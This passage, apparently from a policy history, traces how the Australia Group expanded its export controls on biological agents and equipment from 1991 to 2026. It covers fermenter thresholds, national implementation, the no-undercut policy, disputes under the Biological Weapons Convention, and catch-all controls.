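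In June 2002 the group lowered the threshold to 20 litres. The 150-litre fermenter already needed a licence, so the change affected much smaller equipment. Members had drawn up the original list with government programmes like Iraq's in mind. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, they worried about terrorists, who might work on a smaller scale.

In ten years the group reduced the fermenter threshold to a fifteenth of its original size, which brought many more ordinary laboratory purchases into the licensing system. The threshold in the 2025 list is still 20 litres, but the controls now explicitly include disposable fermenters and some components. Fermenters below 20 litres remain on the awareness list.

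### From agreement to national law

For years, the United States had listed the microorganisms that exporters could send abroad freely and required a licence for all the others, which numbered many thousands. In July 1992 it replaced this system with a list of 37 microorganisms and 10 toxins, based on the group's tentative lists. Exporters needed a licence to send these to any country except Canada, whereas the 1991 equipment controls had applied to 28 named countries.

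Licence applications for microorganisms fell to less than a quarter of their earlier average in the first six weeks. GAO also found that nine of the 11 applications Commerce had refused in the previous three and a half years were for organisms that no longer needed a licence. It concluded that the old system had mostly covered items of marginal concern. That is probably right, but the reasoning is partly circular, because GAO used the group's new list to decide what was marginal. Officials presumably had some reason to refuse those nine sales.

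A State Department official slightly overstated the American lead on equipment controls in December 1992, telling Odessey that the United States had introduced its controls a few months earlier, in anticipation of the group's decision. It had controlled its own list of four types of equipment since March 1991. But GAO found that the September 1992 rule, which contained the group's seven items, was only a proposal, and that Commerce planned to bring the new controls into effect after the group agreed.

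Companies did not always follow the new regulations. One leading American manufacturer made 28 shipments of toxins without licences in the first 15 days because its staff thought the controls applied only to genetically modified toxins. Between March 1991 and August 1992, the Commerce Department received only two applications to export biological equipment. One official thought the number was unusually low and suggested that exporters might not know about the rules.

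Germany introduced controls on microorganisms, toxins and equipment in stages and had largely completed them by February 1992, ten months before the group adopted its main lists. It also required companies to appoint a senior manager or partner as "export officer", personally responsible for the company's export controls. An Australian embassy official told GAO that only three other members had any biological controls at that point. Switzerland controlled certain dual-use equipment, and Sweden and Finland controlled high-containment facilities.

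The United States took nine months to put the plant list into law, through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994). The US list did not match the group's exactly. It included a fungus that attacks maize, *Ustilago maydis*, which was on neither of the group's plant lists, and a rice bacterium that was only on the group's awareness list. It also listed the fungus that causes brown spot of rice twice, under two different names. An exporter could have needed a licence in one member country for a sample that companies in another could send without one, even though both had agreed to the same list.

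### The no-undercut policy

Even with identical lists, members could make different decisions about the same buyer. If the United States refused to license a 400-litre fermenter for a suspicious buyer, another member could approve the sale of a similar one, even after hearing of the refusal. In June 1993 the members agreed on procedures to ensure that they would all respect a refusal by any one of them.

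The policy's text, as Romania's National Agency for Export Controls published it in 2005, requires less than the word "respect" suggests. A member may approve an export that is "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused, but it must consult that member first. The second government would have to discuss the fermenter with Washington, but could still approve the sale if the two disagreed. The duty to consult ends if the refusal expires or the first government withdraws it.

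An export counts as essentially identical if it involves the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, and is going to the same consignee. The consignee condition is a significant limitation, since Iraq had ordered its cultures through a university and its equipment through a trade ministry. The 2005 text also excludes refusals under national catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items. Under those terms, a government that blocked the sale of a 150-litre fermenter in 1994 could not have required the other members to consult it before selling the same buyer another one, because fermenters of that size were not listed until the 1995 review lowered the threshold.

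## How did the expansion change the group's role, and what did critics object to?

By June 1993 the group's rules applied to many people who had probably never needed an export licence. The chemical controls had mainly affected manufacturers and traders, who sell in bulk and often employ someone to handle export paperwork. The biological controls also covered universities, public health laboratories, biotechnology companies and culture collections, which keep microorganisms and supply them to researchers. A scientist who posts a vial of a listed bacterium to a colleague abroad is exporting it, even if nobody pays. The members also had to allow for medical use, and according to Mathews they eventually exempted botulinum toxin packaged as a medicine that a government had authorised for sale.

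The members usually changed the chemical lists in response to what buyers were seeking, but they often changed the biological lists because biology had advanced, which gave the group a permanent technical job. Nobody seems to have expected this in June 1993. Mathews recalls that the participants thought the technical issues were largely settled and hoped the lists would need only maintenance. By 2004 the members had increased the number of controlled human pathogens from 37 to 51 and the number of toxins from 10 to 19.

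### What the Chemical Weapons Convention left uncovered

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators finished in 1992, might have left the group with little to do, because it created an international inspectorate and restricted trade in the chemicals on its schedules. Brockmann writes that non-aligned states thought the convention's Article XI, on economic and technological development, would rule out other barriers to the chemical trade. The group's members replied that their controls were consistent with the convention and helped it to work. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written in about 2000, argued that countries needed efficient licensing to carry out the convention's own limits on transfers, and that the group could still help to harmonise that licensing.

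This argument hardly applied to the biological lists. The CWC covers toxins, because they are poisonous chemicals, and its schedules include ricin and saxitoxin. It does not cover bacteria, viruses or fungi. The Biological Weapons Convention does, but it had no organisation that could take over the group's work. In September 1991 its parties asked government experts to examine possible verification measures, without authorising them to negotiate any. Later negotiations on a verification protocol failed, and the Acronym Institute reported that this failure quickly came to dominate the BWC review conference of late 2001.

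The expansion gave the members a reason to keep meeting whatever happened to the chemical controls. That was probably not their motive, because they had put biological weapons on their agenda in 1989, well before the CWC was finished.

### The dispute over Articles III and X

Developing countries objected to export controls on biological materials before the group had adopted its lists. In September 1991, while the experts were still early in their work, 78 parties to the BWC met in Geneva to review the treaty. Kötter and Müller, researchers at a peace institute in Frankfurt, describe the debate in *Das Nichtverbreitungsregime für biologische Waffen* (1992). Kötter attended the conference as an observer.

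Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Cuba and Nigeria were reportedly among the countries that opposed discriminatory controls and obstacles to peaceful cooperation. China wanted the conference to condemn any restriction on international cooperation in biotechnology. The critics based their case on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which promises peaceful exchange. A country that joins the convention has already renounced biological weapons, yet a group of suppliers to which it does not belong may refuse it a fermenter for its vaccine factory, on evidence it cannot see. Some delegations also warned that restrictions would discourage other countries from joining the convention.

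The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) records very different proposals from the two sides. Nigeria wanted the non-proliferation duties in Article III to apply only to trade with countries outside the convention, so that parties would have "unimpeded access" to biological agents, toxins and equipment for peaceful purposes. Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted every party to set up national controls and authorise a relevant transfer only when satisfied that the convention permitted the intended use.

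Some poorer countries also proposed controls, so the split was not simply between rich and poor. Peru, Chile, Panama and Venezuela proposed controls on transfers to countries outside the convention. Romania, which had not yet joined the Australia Group, proposed a licensing system and listed the items it would cover.

The parties adopted by consensus a final declaration that gave something to each side. They agreed that governments should authorise relevant transfers only for purposes that the convention does not prohibit, and called on all parties to take "appropriate measures" under Article III. But they also agreed that the article "should not be used to impose restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers for peaceful purposes. Under Article X, they urged developed countries to promote technology transfer, particularly to developing countries.

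These commitments are compatible as long as everyone knows what the buyer intends. An exporting government that is unsure risks either helping a weapons programme or obstructing a vaccine factory. The declaration gave no guidance on how much doubt would justify a refusal.

### How well the evidence supports each side

The group's defenders had a strong answer to Nigeria, because a country's membership of the convention was poor evidence of its intentions. Iraq had ratified the convention that spring and was at the conference as a full party, where its delegates said that it had only ever had a research centre for defensive purposes. Under Nigeria's proposal, Iraq could have claimed unimpeded access. The Soviet Union was also a party, and by 1992, as Kötter and Müller note, the Russian government had admitted that Soviet research had gone beyond what the convention allowed.

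The group was closed, as the critics said. Odessey lists its 22 members in December 1992 as Western European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Kötter and Müller considered the group's controls necessary and completely legitimate, but thought they deepened developing countries' sense of discrimination. They criticised industrial countries for deciding non-proliferation policy among themselves and then presenting the results, without warning, even to developing countries that wanted to cooperate.

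Some critics later joined the group. Argentina had tried to become a spokesman for the more radical developing countries at the conference, according to the same account, but it applied to join the group only 15 months later. India joined in 2018.

The complaint that members decide for themselves who is suspect is harder to answer. In its *Background Paper*, the group says that members deny an export "only if there is particular concern" that it will be diverted to weapons. Members may well behave this way, but each government judges its own concerns, and the intelligence behind them is usually secret. An international inspectorate might have given a suspected buyer a way to clear its name. The United States, one of the strongest supporters of export controls, was also the leading sceptic about verifying the BWC, which Kötter and Müller saw as a contradiction. However, several of the group's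 critics also urged caution about inspections, namely China, India, Cuba and Nigeria, while Brazil supported a verification protocol.

There is much less evidence that the controls damaged peaceful trade. The chairman's summary of the 1991 debate gives no example of a hospital or vaccine plant that had failed to get something it needed. American figures suggest refusals were rare, even under the much broader licensing system the United States used until 1992.

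But one country's refusals are an incomplete measure of the harm, since they leave out delays, the cost of paperwork and orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal. The group's own paper contains no figures on refusals or lost trade. The effect was probably small overall, but it may not have been for a laboratory in a country that several members distrusted.

The convention has grown from 118 parties at the time of the conference to more than 180 today, so the warning that export controls would keep countries out looks weak in hindsight. Some countries might still have joined sooner without the controls.

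### Did the biological controls work?

When the members adopted most of the biological lists in December 1992, they claimed success only for the older chemical controls. According to the communiqué that Odessey quotes, the group had "clearly raised the cost of acquiring an offensive chemical weapons capability" by closing off some sources and diverting delivery routes. Several years later, the members repeated the claim in their *Background Paper* and added that "similar results are hoped for" with biological weapons. They also acknowledged that export licensing could not completely block either kind of weapon in the longer term.

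The effect of the biological controls is very hard to measure. Members keep their notices of refusals confidential, so outsiders cannot count them. Even a full count would miss buyers who gave up before applying. It would also include some legitimate buyers whom officials had wrongly suspected, and others who later bought the same thing elsewhere. If a government refuses almost nothing, this could be because its controls deter weapons programmes or because those programmes buy from other countries.

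Iraq is the best-documented case because UN inspectors reconstructed much of its purchasing. The export refusals of 1988 delayed part of its research, but Iraq found substitutes at home and still produced weapons. This suggests that controls can slow a determined government without stopping it. The refusals came more than four years before the group's members adopted its biological lists, so the case is not evidence about those lists.

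The lists also came too late to affect what Iraq already had, including anthrax cultures that it had received by 1988 and could keep growing. From August 1990 a United Nations embargo covered nearly all trade with Iraq, so even a sharp fall in its purchases after 1991 would be weak evidence of the Australia Group's effect.

The members were more confident that they had made their industries aware of the risks. They wrote in the same paper that, particularly since the Gulf War, the public in most member countries had demanded that national products not contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Export licensing can help meet that demand even if a weapons programme finds other suppliers. By this standard the biological controls probably did some good, because many exporters had known very little about the problem. But the group was assessing itself, and nobody seems to have measured awareness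 before and after the controls.

### Catch-all controls and the 2002 guidelines

The lists could never cover everything a weapons programme might use. They omitted growth medium and small fermenters, for example. The members therefore adopted a catch-all control, which depends on the buyer rather than the item. An exporter would normally need no licence to sell a university a 15-litre fermenter, because the current threshold is 20 litres. If there were reason to think the university was buying it for a weapons programme, the exporter would need a licence, and the government could refuse it.

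In June 2002 the members adopted formal, public guidelines with a catch-all clause. The Australia Group said it was the first export control regime to include one in such guidelines. The members also agreed for the first time to control intangible transfers, meaning knowledge that crosses a border without any physical object, such as production instructions in an email. This mattered especially in biology, where a skilled adviser may be more useful to a weapons programme than another piece of equipment.

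Catch-all controls fill a gap, but they strengthen the objection about who decides, because buyers can look up the threshold for a fermenter but not whether a foreign government suspects them. Publishing the guidelines made the general rules clearer to outsiders, but not how governments would apply them to a particular buyer.

### How non-members came to use the lists

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, some former critics became more willing to accept the group's lists. Mathews writes that a growing number of BWC parties outside the group saw the lists as a way to carry out their duties under Article III. He was an insider with an interest in the lists' success, but later developments support his account.

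The most important of these was UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. It requires every country to have "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods passing through its territory. Unlike the Australia Group's guidelines, the resolution is binding. A government writing its first export controls has good reason to use an existing list such as the group's, although the resolution does not require it to.

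Brockmann reports that most of the countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists. Some use them as a reference, while others adopt the European Union's list of dual-use items, which incorporates them. Foreign assistance programmes encouraged this, so adoption is not purely a sign of approval for the group.

Resolution 1540 weakened the argument that export controls were merely a practice of rich suppliers, because it required all states to have them. But it did not give non-members a say in what the lists contain, so a country may now require licences for items on the 2025 version of a list it had no part in drafting.

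### The group in 2025 and 2026

The group, now 42 countries and the European Union, maintains five common control lists. Two cover chemicals and chemical equipment, and the other three cover biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Most of the lists therefore concern biological weapons, which were not on the group's agenda for its first four years.

The old dispute has moved to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions proposed by China on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. According to Brockmann, many countries saw them as criticism of the Australia Group and similar regimes. Every member of the group voted against them or abstained. India abstained each time, while Argentina abstained twice and then voted against the 2024 resolution. Kazakhstan, the only country that has formally committed to the group's guidelines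 without joining, voted for all three.

These votes are a poor measure of opposition to the Australia Group itself. Brockmann thinks the resolutions also attracted support because of wider grievances about sanctions, national export controls and particular licensing decisions. The votes show that the Article X argument still appeals to many governments, but not that biological controls have greatly reduced their countries' trade.

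Brockmann criticises the group for having had no major reform in the past ten years, despite calls to modernise it. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, and the group publishes less practical guidance than some other export control regimes do. Observers blame the consensus rule, the small number of meetings and a lack of high-level political support. But Brockmann finds that the group has been more consistent than the other regimes in agreeing on changes to its control lists. Russia belongs to the other regimes but not to the Australia Group, so the group has avoided some of the paralysis that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

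Brockmann recommends that the group seek more members and adherents, especially from regions with few of either, and publish more of its guidance. Broader membership would help answer the complaint that a small club writes the rules, but it might also make the lists harder to update, because every new member would have a veto.
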